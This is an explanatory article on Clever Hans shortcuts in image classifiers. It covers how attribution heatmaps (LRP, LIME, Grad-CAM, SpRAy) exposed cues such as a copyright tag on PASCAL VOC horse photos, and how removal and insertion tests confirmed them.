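# Clever Hans shortcuts in real datasets: what attribution methods found and how it was confirmed

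## What is a Clever Hans shortcut, and what can a heatmap say about it?

An image classifier is a program that learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. Sometimes it gets the right label by relying on an incidental feature that happens to appear with that label in the collection, such as a copyright mark in the corner of horse photographs, a ruler beside a skin lesion, or a metal marker that one hospital puts on its chest X-rays. Researchers call this a Clever Hans shortcut, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s. A classifier with such a shortcut can do well on test pictures from the same collection, because they share the incidental feature, and then fail on pictures from elsewhere. The problem persists in larger models. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through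 Generating Counterexamples*, point to large general-purpose pathology models that encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' ways of preparing tissue.

An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a pixel, a score for its contribution to one prediction, and a heatmap shows those scores as colours over the picture. In several well-known cases the heatmap highlighted an accidental feature, and people now cite these cases as proof that attribution methods can expose shortcuts. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the heatmap showed and how much came from other tests. The horse Clever Hans is a useful first case because the man who exposed him had no heatmap and relied entirely on experiments.

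### The horse and his questioner

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, and answered by tapping a front hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then took over the investigation, and his account appeared in English in 1911.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap out the number shown on a card, he was right in 98% of trials if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% if nobody had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men knew the total, he got 29 of 31 right on the same kind of problem.

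So the answer came from the questioner, but by what route? Von Osten believed that Hans could hear unspoken thoughts, and he had experiments to support this. In 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, by ear-muffs for instance, the horse failed 95% of the time, and in 28 trials with the sound let through he never failed. Pfungst repeated the trials and found that Hans still gave correct answers with his hearing supposedly blocked. He then fitted large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 when he could not. (Smaller blinders had given muddled results, because the horse could peer round them.)

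Pfungst eventually noticed that Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up very slightly at the right count. To confirm this, Pfungst gave the signals himself at the wrong moments. He asked for 3 plus 4, stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14.

The blinders removed the signal, and the false head movements gave it at the wrong time. Researchers now test image classifiers in the same two ways. A removal test edits the suspect feature out of an image, and an insertion test edits it into an image that lacked it. Both measure how much the model's output changes.

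### Informative cues and cues that a model uses

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, apply the horse's name to models that base a decision on a spurious correlation in the training data. A *cue* is the accidental feature, whether or not any model uses it. A cue is *informative* if it is statistically associated with the label in the data. A model *relies* on a cue if the cue's presence or absence changes the model's output. A Clever Hans shortcut requires an informative cue that is not part of what the label means, and a model that relies on it.

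Suppose a collection holds 100 photographs of poisonous mushrooms and 100 of edible ones, and a red glove shows at the edge of 30 of the poisonous ones and none of the edible ones. The glove is highly informative, because every picture with one shows a poisonous mushroom, compared with 70 of the 170 pictures without one (about 41%). If a model computes its answer entirely from the shape of the cap, painting out the glove would not change its output, so the model does not rely on the glove. A second model might add to its "poisonous" score whenever there is red near the edge. The two models could have identical accuracy on this collection, and counting gloves could not tell them apart, because the count describes only the photographs and not how a model uses them. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) reports a real pair of models that differed in roughly this way over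 the copyright tag on horse photographs, although the two had trained on different editions of the data.

### How attribution methods share out a prediction

Several of the best-known cases come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. LRP starts from the score at the output and goes back through the layers, and at every neuron it divides the score, now called relevance, among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed:

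Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, typically the input's value times its weight, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j to be distributed among its inputs. One input may feed several neurons, so the outer sum adds up its share of relevance from each.

For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 might have two inputs. The first has the value 3 and the weight 1, so it contributes 3. The second has the value 0.5 and the weight 2, so it contributes 1. The total is 4, so the first input receives 3/4 = 0.75 of the relevance and the second receives 1/4 = 0.25. These shares add up to the neuron's relevance of 1. If the same holds at every step down to the pixels, the pixel scores add up to the model's output.

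Negative contributions can make the shares very large. If the second weight is changed to −2, the contributions become 3 and −1, with a total of 2, so the shares are 1.5 and −0.5, which still add up to 1. But if the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1 and the shares become 30 and −29. Bach and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. One adds a small number to the divisor, which keeps the shares moderate but loses some relevance. The other splits the positive and negative contributions separately and gives each side a fixed weight. With weights of 2 and 1, the neuron with contributions 3 and −1 passes down 2 and −1. A version that counts only positive contributions passes down 1 and 0. These rules produce different heatmaps from the same neuron, so an LRP heatmap reflects the analyst's choice of rule as well as the model.

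The simplest of the other methods uses *gradients*, which measure how fast the class score changes as each pixel changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues object that this describes how the prediction would vary but doesn't explain what produced it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) note in *Why Should I Trust You?* that gradients are also close to zero when a model is confident.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) presents *Integrated Gradients*, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual picture. It multiplies each pixel's total by the change in that pixel's value, and the scores add up to the difference in output between baseline and picture. If the baseline is black, a pixel that is also black in the picture gets no score because its value doesn't change, a drawback that *Understanding Integrated Gradients with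 SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. A perfectly black ink mark could therefore determine the prediction without showing up on the heatmap.

*Class activation maps* use the last convolutional layer of a network, where each channel is a coarse grid recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place. The method weights the channels by their importance for the class and adds them up. The original version takes the weights from the network's final layer. Grad-CAM, a later version that works with more kinds of network, takes them from gradients and keeps only the positive part of the result. The grid is often 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, and the software stretches it over the whole picture, so a small token appears as a blur that also covers the area around it.

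*Occlusion* uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It covers one patch of the picture with grey, runs the model again, records how far the score falls, and repeats this for each patch. This is close to a removal test, except that a grey square is itself unusual in a photograph. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues propose, is similar. It greys out random combinations of patches and fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, and each patch's weight in that formula is its score.

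### What the colours mean

A positive score marks evidence for the class being explained, a negative score marks evidence against it, and a score near zero means that the method found little contribution either way. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a paper on tissue images, shows positive scores in red and negative scores in blue. Bach and colleagues show an LRP heatmap for the class "sheep" from a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that pools many small local patterns into one description of the picture. The grass has positive scores, and a human face has negative ones, which means that the face lowers the "sheep" score.

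A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which property of that part mattered. If the heatmap highlights grass, the model may be responding to green, to fine texture, or to anything in the lower half of the frame. A model can also rely on a property that has no particular location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", where no patch matters more than any other. Bender and colleagues add that attribution can miss sensitivity to an object's size or position, and that it cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

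Most of these methods, including LRP, gradients and class activation maps, also analyze the picture without altering the cue, so heat on a ruler is only a reason to suspect that the model relies on the ruler. Pfungst was in a similar position after he noticed the head movements but before he tried making them himself.

### Where the heatmap came in

A published shortcut usually comes with a striking heatmap, but the image alone doesn't show when in the investigation it was made. Sometimes researchers discover the cue from the heatmap. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, this happened with the horse photographs, where the tag had gone unnoticed in a collection of 9,963 pictures until heat in one corner led to a closer look.

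Sometimes the heatmap was consistent with what people already suspected. Participants in PASCAL VOC, the image-recognition contest that produced those same photographs, had long speculated about how much classifiers relied on an object's surroundings. When Bach and colleagues computed heatmaps for the class "boat", most of the relevance for the Fisher vector model fell on the water.

In some cases, *other tests showed the cue and the heatmap only illustrated it*. Suppose a classifier loses accuracy at a second hospital. Its developers trace the loss to a marker on the X-rays by editing the marker out, and then make a heatmap that highlights it.

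These histories do not carry equal weight. A discovery is the strongest evidence, because the heatmap could have highlighted anything and it highlighted something nobody was looking for. But a list of discoveries leaves out every shortcut that the heatmaps missed, and we can't tell how many there are. Where people already suspected the cue, expectation influences how they read the map. Anyone looking for rulers will count a highlighted patch near a ruler as a hit and dismiss a patch elsewhere as noise. Von Osten's ear-muff trials also came out just as he had predicted. An illustration adds no evidence that the model relies on the cue. It could still test the attribution method, since the answer is known independently, but only if someone computes maps for a whole set of pictures instead of choosing one good one.

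### Cues that nobody planted

The copyright tag and the hospital marker are attractive test cases because they got into the data through ordinary work, and nobody added them to test attribution methods. A researcher who plants a cue has to choose its size, colour and position, and may well choose one that a favoured method finds easily.

Nobody sets how much a model will use a natural cue, so there is no known answer to check a heatmap against. Ribeiro and colleagues had a known answer in one experiment, where they trained classifiers of book and DVD reviews that could use at most ten features for any one review. They knew exactly which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average. No such list exists for a natural cue in a large image model, so researchers have to measure the model's reliance on the cue separately.

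The same paper contains the familiar example of a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues trained this bad classifier intentionally, using 20 photographs they had "hand selected" so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They therefore knew about the cue from how they had built the classifier and from its predictions, before they used the explanations.

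The explanations were produced for an experiment on people. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten predictions, including misclassifications of a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, but this is decent evidence that explanations help people notice a planted cue, though nearly half the students had thought of it from the photographs alone. The experiment did not test whether LIME would reveal a cue that nobody had planted.

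The paper's text example is more useful on this point. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Atheism" and "Christianity" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanation of one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. Ribeiro and colleagues then collected 819 web pages on each subject, and the classifier's accuracy on these was only 57.3%. After they removed many of the suspect words by hand and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. The original classifier had clearly relied on words that were useless outside the newsgroups. But because many words were removed at once, we can't tell how much of its poor accuracy on the web pages was due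 to "Posting".

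## Did the classifier recognise horses by a copyright tag?

The best-known case in photographs involves a cue that covers only a few pixels. It comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a contest dataset with 20 object classes, including "horse". About a fifth of the horse pictures came from the same horse-themed website and carry its copyright tag. The tags, which had gone unnoticed, are usually at the bottom or in the bottom left corner.

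Bach and colleagues described the case in *Analyzing Classifiers*, a 2015 preprint that appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016. Lapuschkin and colleagues returned to it in 2019 with more examples and a long appendix. Sebastian Bach and Sebastian Lapuschkin are the same person, and all five people who wrote the first paper also co-wrote the second, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

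### How the Fisher vector classifier scores a picture

The model that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, made up of twenty separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each class. According to the appendix by Lapuschkin and colleagues, the software first shrinks a picture until its longer side is at most 480 pixels and converts it to greyscale. It then covers the picture with a dense grid of overlapping square patches in four sizes, from about 16 to about 40 pixels across. For each patch, it computes a *SIFT descriptor*, a list of 128 numbers that record how strongly the brightness changes, and in which direction, in each part of the patch. A standard compression step reduces the 128 numbers to 80.

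Next, the model compares the descriptors with a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns, which it learned from the training pictures. The vocabulary is a *Gaussian mixture*: each pattern k is a bell-shaped cloud of descriptors with a centre cₖ, a spread sₖ and a weight πₖ, which is roughly its share of all descriptors. A descriptor l can belong partly to several clouds, and γₖ(l) is the share of it that belongs to cloud k. For every descriptor and every cloud, the model computes three kinds of entry:

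(γₖ(l) − πₖ) / √πₖ

γₖ(l) · ((l − cₖ) / sₖ) / √πₖ

γₖ(l) · ((l − cₖ)² / sₖ² − 1) / √(2πₖ)

The first entry is positive if the descriptor belongs to the cloud more than an average descriptor does. The second gives the direction and distance from the centre, and the third is positive if the descriptor lies further out than is typical for the cloud. For example, a descriptor might be the single number 3, and a cloud might have centre 2, spread 1 and weight 0.25. If 0.8 of the descriptor belongs to this cloud, the entries are 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0. With 80 numbers per descriptor, each cloud needs 1 + 80 + 80 = 161 entries, so the whole vocabulary needs 41,216. The model averages each entry over all the descriptors to get the *Fisher vector*.

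The model computes one such list for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each of the four quarters, then joins the eight lists into one of almost 330,000 numbers. Because the bottom left quarter has its own entries, the model can learn to give weight to lettering there and none to lettering elsewhere.

Before the final step, the model replaces each entry with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the sign, and rescales the list to a fixed length. The square root makes small entries larger relative to big ones. For example, 0.81 is 81 times as large as 0.01, but their square roots, 0.9 and 0.1, differ only by a factor of 9. This may help explain how a tag that affects a small fraction of the patches could have a large effect on the score, although neither paper tests this.

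The last step is a *linear support vector machine*, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight, then sums the products and a constant. If the total is above zero, the detector labels the image "horse".

### Tracing the score back to the pixels

The original LRP covered neural networks and some older classifiers that also pool local patterns, but it relied on the pooled entries being mostly positive. Fisher vector entries can be positive or negative, so Bach and colleagues adapted the method. Their version has three steps.

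The first step is easy because the final score is already a sum. Each entry d receives its own term in that sum, plus an equal share of the constant b:

R_d = w_d φ_d + b/D

Here w_d is the learned weight, φ_d is the entry after the square root and rescaling, and D is the number of entries. The second step divides each entry's relevance among the descriptors that produced it. If m_d(l) is what descriptor l contributed to entry d, then

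R_l = Σ_d [ m_d(l) / (Σ_l′ m_d(l′) ± ε) ] R_d

Here ε is the small number that keeps the shares moderate but loses some relevance. It has the same sign as the sum, so adding it always moves the divisor away from zero.

The third step makes the heatmaps coarse. A SIFT descriptor is a set of histograms computed over a patch, and no learned weight connects it to any one pixel. The method therefore spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the patch. Each pixel in a 40 by 40 patch gets 1/1600 of the relevance, whatever it shows. The relevance assigned to a small tag extends past its edges, and the map does not distinguish the letters from the strip of grass behind them. Resolution is partly a choice for neural networks as well. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) studies how it depends on where the backward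 pass stops.

*Analyzing Classifiers* also tests whether the adapted method identifies parts of the picture that affect the model's output. Bach and colleagues replaced descriptors with random ones drawn from the Gaussian mixture, starting with the most relevant, and measured how the classifier's score fell. The score fell faster when they followed the LRP order than when they replaced descriptors in random order. This is a weak test, but it shows that, on average, the relevance scores identify parts that affect the output.

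### Two models with almost the same result

The comparison model was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, and then trained further on PASCAL VOC pictures. The team tested both models on the 2007 test pictures and measured their *average precision*. This measure ranks all the test pictures by their "horse" score. For each picture that really shows a horse, it takes the fraction of horse pictures among those ranked up to and including that one, then averages these fractions. A perfect ranking gives 100%.

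The Fisher vector model scored 80.45% on "horse", close to the network's 81.60%. This was unusual, because the network was far better on most animals, scoring 74.04% against 49.58% for sheep and 80.77% against 45.90% for birds. Over all 20 classes, the network averaged 72.12% and the Fisher vector model 59.99%. Someone using these figures to decide where to inspect the weaker model would have started with birds, dogs and sheep, and would have counted horses among its successes.

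In the network's heatmap for one horse photograph, the relevance lay on the horse and its rider. Bach and colleagues report that in the Fisher vector model's heatmap for the same photograph, almost all of it lay in the bottom left corner, where a careful look revealed the tag. They also averaged the heatmaps over a random sample of pictures from the class. The Fisher vector model's average had a concentration of heat in the same corner, while the network's had its heat around the centre, where the horses usually are.

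The team used different LRP rules for the two models, so some of the difference between the maps, such as their sharpness, comes from the method. The choice of rule alone seems unlikely to move the attribution from a horse to a corner of the image. But a watermark might receive attribution even if the model doesn't use it, and the heatmaps alone can't rule this out.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why the models differed. The division into quarters makes the Fisher vector model more likely to rely on anything that keeps appearing in the same place. Its training set was also small and not very diverse. The network had already learned to recognise zebras and sorrel horses from ImageNet, so it only had to adapt that knowledge to the new labels.

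These explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't separate them. The Fisher vector model learned from the 2007 edition of the contest pictures and the network from the 2012 edition. The one-fifth figure applies to the 2007 pictures, and if the tag was rare in the later edition, the network had little opportunity to learn it. The network's software also shrank pictures to 256 pixels on the longer side and cut out squares of 227 pixels. The shrinking would have made the tag about half as large as it was for the Fisher vector model, and the cropping might have trimmed it. Bach and colleagues suggest that low resolution kept the network from using the texture of sheep's wool, and it could have done the same for small print. So the result shows that this network did not use this tag, but not that neural networks in general are less prone to such shortcuts.

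### Removing the tag and adding it

The tags were in both the training set and the test set, so a model that used them benefited on both, and ordinary testing had not exposed the problem. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tags appear "distinctively" on horse images, which makes them an informative cue. To test whether the model relied on the tags, they edited pictures.

Researchers show two horse photographs with the copyright tag edited out. The Fisher vector model had correctly classified both as horses, but it missed the horses without the tag. For one of these photographs, the neural network's output and heatmap hardly changed. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model correctly found no horse in it, but classified it as a horse once they added the tag.

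These are the same two tests that Pfungst used on the real Hans, and the results were just as clear. They establish that the model relied on the tag in these pictures. The insertion is especially persuasive because the picture showed a car in a meadow, with no horse. However, meadows are a common setting for horses, so the background could have brought the score close to the threshold before the tag was added. A second version with the car on a city street would have shown whether the tag was enough without the meadow.

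The edits covered three pictures, which the authors had chosen as illustrations. Neither paper reports removing the tag from all the tagged pictures and measuring the average precision again, or adding it to a random sample of pictures without horses. We therefore know that the effect exists but not how often removing the tag would change the classifier's answer.

Lapuschkin and colleagues came closest to a result for the whole dataset by comparing horse pictures in the test set with and without a tag. They measured *recall*, the fraction of these pictures that a model recognises as horses. The Fisher vector model had considerably higher recall for tagged pictures. The network's recall was about the same for both groups, which suggests that the tagged pictures were not simply easier. But the pictures from one website may well share other features, such as a style of framing or a type of event,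 and the Fisher vector model could have been responding to some of those as well.

The paper's own results show how this kind of comparison can mislead. Both models also had higher recall on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees, not the hurdles. According to the paper, photographers often caught the jumping horses from the front, which made them look tall and narrow, and the network did well on tall, narrow horses. The hurdles just happened to be in the same pictures. Only an edit that changes nothing but the tag can rule out a similar coincidence for the tag.

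### Was the tag the main cue?

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the model was "relying mainly on the easily identifiable source tag". In the preprint, Bach and colleagues had written more cautiously that the decision was "in large part" based on the tag. The one-fifth figure is enough to show that the stronger wording can't be right for the class as a whole.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 pictures, including 100 of horses, and 20 of the horse pictures have the tag. A detector that responded only to the tag would rank those 20 first and scatter the other 80 at random among the rest. Its average precision would be about 27%, compared with the 80.45% that the Fisher vector model reached.

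One can also calculate how well the model must have done on horses without a tag. If all 20 tagged pictures came first, they would contribute 20 percentage points to the average. The other 80 pictures would have to supply the remaining 60.45 points, so the mean precision at those pictures would have to be 60.45/0.8, or about 76%. These figures are approximate because the 2007 contest used a slightly different formula that samples the ranking at fixed points. So the model ranked most of the horses without a tag well above most of the pictures without a horse. Even if removing every tag had made the model miss every tagged horse, it would have lost only one horse picture in five.

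The classifier must have relied on something else in the other four fifths of the horse pictures. Many of those came from show-jumping tournaments, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identify the hurdles as a decisive feature. They also note that the pixels showing the horses received relatively little relevance, but when they clustered the heatmaps, one cluster highlighted the horse and rider. So the model seems to have used a mixture of tags, hurdles, other surroundings and some features of the animals. The evidence for hurdles is weaker than for the tag because it comes from heatmaps and the confounded recall comparison, and the team doesn't report testing a picture with the hurdle edited out.

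Even for pictures that have a tag, the edits alone can't tell us whether the classifier relied mainly on it, because a changed answer shows only that the score crossed zero. In one hypothetical picture, the tag contributes 0.5 to the score and everything else contributes −0.2, for a total of 0.3. Removing the tag lowers the score to −0.2, so the model misses the horse. In a second picture, the tag also contributes 0.5, but the horse and its surroundings contribute 2.0 and the constant is −2.2. The scores with and without the tag are the same as in the first picture, even though the horse and its surroundings contributed four times as much as the tag.

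The heatmap helps here because it divides the score among the parts of the picture. In the published example, almost all the relevance was in the corner, as in the first imaginary picture, so "mainly" is a fair description for that photograph. The two papers describe the map after the edit differently. Bach and colleagues write that removing the tag "completely changes" it, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the heat on the tag vanished and the rest stayed the same. With nearly all the heat in one place, these can both be true if the first description refers to the overall look and the second to the remaining parts. It is less certain how typical that photograph was of the tagged fifth. The average heatmaps suggest that heat in the corner was common, but they don't show how the relevance was divided in each picture.

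Where the tag was present, it was often a strong cue and sometimes a decisive one. This is a serious fault, but the model also detected many horses without tags, which weakens the 2019 paper's prediction that it is "likely to not detect horses on the real-world data". It might well fail on horses in a stable or on a street, where there are neither tags nor hurdles, but the team did not test it on pictures from outside the contest.

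### Boats, water and the use of context

Bach and colleagues wanted to measure how much each model used the surroundings of an object, and for this they had the rectangles that the contest organisers had drawn around every labelled object. They defined the *outside-inside relevance ratio* as the average relevance of a pixel outside the rectangle divided by the average relevance of a pixel inside it:

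μ = [ (1/|P_out|) Σ_{q ∈ P_out} R_q ] / [ (1/|P_in|) Σ_{p ∈ P_in} R_p ]

P_out and P_in are the sets of pixels outside and inside the rectangle, |P| is the number of pixels in a set, and R is a pixel's relevance. The 2019 version counts only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means that background pixels matter as much, on average, as pixels on the object, and a ratio near 0 means that the background hardly matters.

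| Class | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The ratio for horses is surprisingly low at 0.40, only eighth among the 20 classes for the Fisher vector model, behind birds and potted plants. Anyone relying on this ratio to look for shortcuts would probably have missed the tag, because the ratio averages over all the background pixels in a picture and then over all the pictures in a class. For example, if the rectangle around a horse fills 40% of the frame, and the tag and the horse each receive half of the relevance, the ratio for that picture is (0.5/0.6)/(0.5/0.4), or about 0.67. If four other pictures in the class have no tag and ratios of 0.33, the average for all five is 0.40.

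The ratio has other weaknesses. A rectangle around an aeroplane that is taking off includes a lot of sky, so some of the relevance on the sky counts as relevance on the aeroplane. The network's high figures for chairs and sofas come largely from images of living rooms. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that several classes of furniture often appear together in these images, and that both models had trouble telling them apart.

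For boats, however, the high ratio fits the heatmaps, which Lapuschkin and colleagues found highlighted the water in almost all the boat pictures. Average precision barely reflected this reliance on water, at 70.88% against the network's 77.20%. Some boats had negative relevance because they hid part of the water or interrupted the horizon. A person who blocked the view of the water also had negative relevance, although people appear in nearly a third of the boat pictures and might have been expected to count in favour of "boat".

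A model that recognises boats by water has a Clever Hans shortcut, because water isn't part of what "boat" means. But most boats are on water, so the shortcut would still work on most photographs from elsewhere, while the copyright tag would be useless on any picture from another website. Water is also present across the boat class, which makes it much more plausible that the model relied mainly on water to recognise boats than that it relied mainly on the tag to recognise horses.

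The direct evidence is weaker, though. The main test that Lapuschkin and colleagues describe is a single picture of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector model labelled it "aeroplane", with strong evidence against "boat", while in the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". This would be expected if the Fisher vector model needed water to recognise a boat. But a wreck on a beach also differs from an ordinary boat in shape and condition, and the Fisher vector model may have had trouble with those too. A photograph of an intact boat with only the water replaced would have been a cleaner test.

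## Does searching many heatmaps at once find more shortcuts?

Researchers found the copyright tag on horse photographs by looking at individual heatmaps and noticing heat in a corner. This is slow, and someone who checks a few dozen heatmaps can easily miss a cue that matters in one picture out of fifty. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all the heatmaps for a class into groups so a person only has to inspect a few examples from each. They used it to find a shortcut in their neural network that they had missed when looking through the heatmaps by eye. A later search of ImageNet produced many more candidates, but some had little effect on the model when researchers tested them.

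### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

SpRAy starts with LRP heatmaps for every picture in a class and shrinks them to the same size. For the PASCAL VOC pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell. They report similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

The software then links each heatmap to the k others that are most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of pictures (about 7 for 1,000 pictures). It records the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second table, D, has the number of links for each heatmap along its diagonal. The difference between them is the *graph Laplacian*:

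L = D − W

To see why this is useful, give each heatmap i any number vᵢ. Multiplying L by these numbers on both sides gives

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. It is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps form two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero. For this reason, L has one *eigenvalue* of zero for every separate group. (The eigenvalues are the values that vᵀLv takes along the matrix's own characteristic directions.) When there are only a few links between two groups, one of these zeros becomes a small positive number. A sudden jump from small eigenvalues to larger ones, known as an *eigengap*, therefore suggests how many groups there are.

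For example, suppose three heatmaps have heat in the corner, three have heat in the centre, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. If a link is added between a corner heatmap and a centre heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The largest jump still comes after the second value, which indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, which let them compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

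A standard clustering program then assigns each heatmap to a group. An optional last step, t-SNE, plots the heatmaps in two dimensions, with similar ones close together.

Software can do all of these calculations, but a person has to choose the grid and the number of neighbours, and judge whether a gap is large enough to matter. Someone also has to look at pictures from each group, work out what they have in common, and decide whether it is part of what the label means. The procedure does not include changing a picture to see whether the model's output changes.

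### Four groups of horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the Fisher vector model, the older classifier that had used the copyright tag. The eigenvalues for "horse" had clear gaps after the third and fourth, and the researchers identified four groups:

- pictures where the heat was on the horse and rider
- upright (portrait) pictures where it was on the tag
- pictures where it was on wooden hurdles and other riding surroundings
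- wide (landscape) pictures where it was on the tag

They write that SpRAy provided this summary "without any human interaction", but only the sorting was automatic. It takes a person to recognize that a patch of heat lies on a copyright tag, and the team already knew about the tag from its earlier work. So this was a check on whether SpRAy could find a known cue, not a new discovery.

When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of the heatmaps, the groups reflected similar scenes and colours. The neural network's heatmaps for the same photographs formed one connected group. This is fairly convincing evidence that the tag groups depended on how the Fisher vector model used the pictures. SpRAy also identified the right class. It ranked the 20 classes for this model by their second eigenvalue, where a low value suggests separate groups, and put "horse" first and "boat" second. The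 outside-inside relevance ratio had put horses only eighth.

The one tag probably produced two groups because shrinking tall and wide pictures to the same grid puts the tag's heat in different cells. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell and has no information about what the picture shows there. Suppose each heatmap has one unit of relevance, all in a single cell. The distance between two such heatmaps is 0 if the cells are the same and √2 if they differ, however far apart they are. A tag that appeared in a different place in every photograph would therefore be very hard to find this way, even if the model relied on it every time.

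### The strips above and below aeroplanes

The researchers discovered a new shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed less reliant on shortcuts than the other model because its heatmaps usually highlighted the object. The eigenvalues for its "aeroplane" heatmaps had unusually large gaps. In a small group of these heatmaps, the researchers found heat along the top and bottom edges of the pictures.

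The software added the edges while preparing the photographs for the network, which accepts only square pictures. It shrank each photograph, filled the missing space by copying the pixels at the border, and then cut out the 227-pixel square. A photograph in the common 4:3 format shrinks to 256 by 192 pixels, so it gets a 32-pixel strip above and another below, and about 17 pixels of each remain after the cut. If the photograph shows an aeroplane in a clear sky, the strips are plain blue. Pictures of other subjects have strips too, but plain sky-coloured ones are much more common with aeroplanes.

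Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. To test whether the network relied on the strips, they prepared the test pictures in five other ways and measured the average change in the "aeroplane" score:

| Preparation | Change on aeroplane pictures, compared with copying the border |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the strips | Largest fall |
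| One random colour | Smaller fall than with noise |
| Cropping to a square, with no strips | Fall |
| Mirroring the edge of the picture | Fall |
| Sky blue | Smaller fall than with cropping, and much smaller than with a random colour |

The result for noise is hard to interpret alone, because noisy strips are unusual and might lower the score for any class. Cropping also removes part of the photograph and enlarges the rest. The best evidence comes from the test pictures *without* aeroplanes. Sky-coloured strips raised their average "aeroplane" score, while noise, mirroring and cropping lowered it. Covering a useful part of a picture could explain a fall in the score, but it can't easily explain the rise with sky-coloured strips.

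This is better evidence than the team had for the horse tag, where it edited only three pictures. The test without aeroplanes used about 3,800 wide pictures and 900 tall ones. Constant strips had more effect above and below the wide pictures than at the sides of the tall ones, which fits the heatmaps. However, the researchers measured the average score, not how many pictures changed label, and they note that the network did not mainly depend on the strips to recognise aeroplanes. The network's low outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes would have reassured anyone checking for shortcuts, so SpRAy found something that the other measures and the earlier inspection had missed.

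### From 20 classes to 1,000

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) added a score that ranks classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into groups, because reading 1,000 sets of eigenvalues would be tedious. Several of them, including Lapuschkin, had also worked on the original SpRAy paper.

The score comes from *Fisher discriminant analysis*, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. Suppose each heatmap is a single number, and one class has the groups {0, 1} and {9, 10}, with group averages of 0.5 and 9.5 and an overall average of 5. The squared distances from the group averages to the overall average add up to 40.5, and the squared distances from the members to their own group average add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. For the groups {0, 4} and {6, 10}, the ratio is 18/16, or about 1.1. The real calculation uses many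 dimensions, and Anders and colleagues average the result over several ways of dividing the heatmaps into groups.

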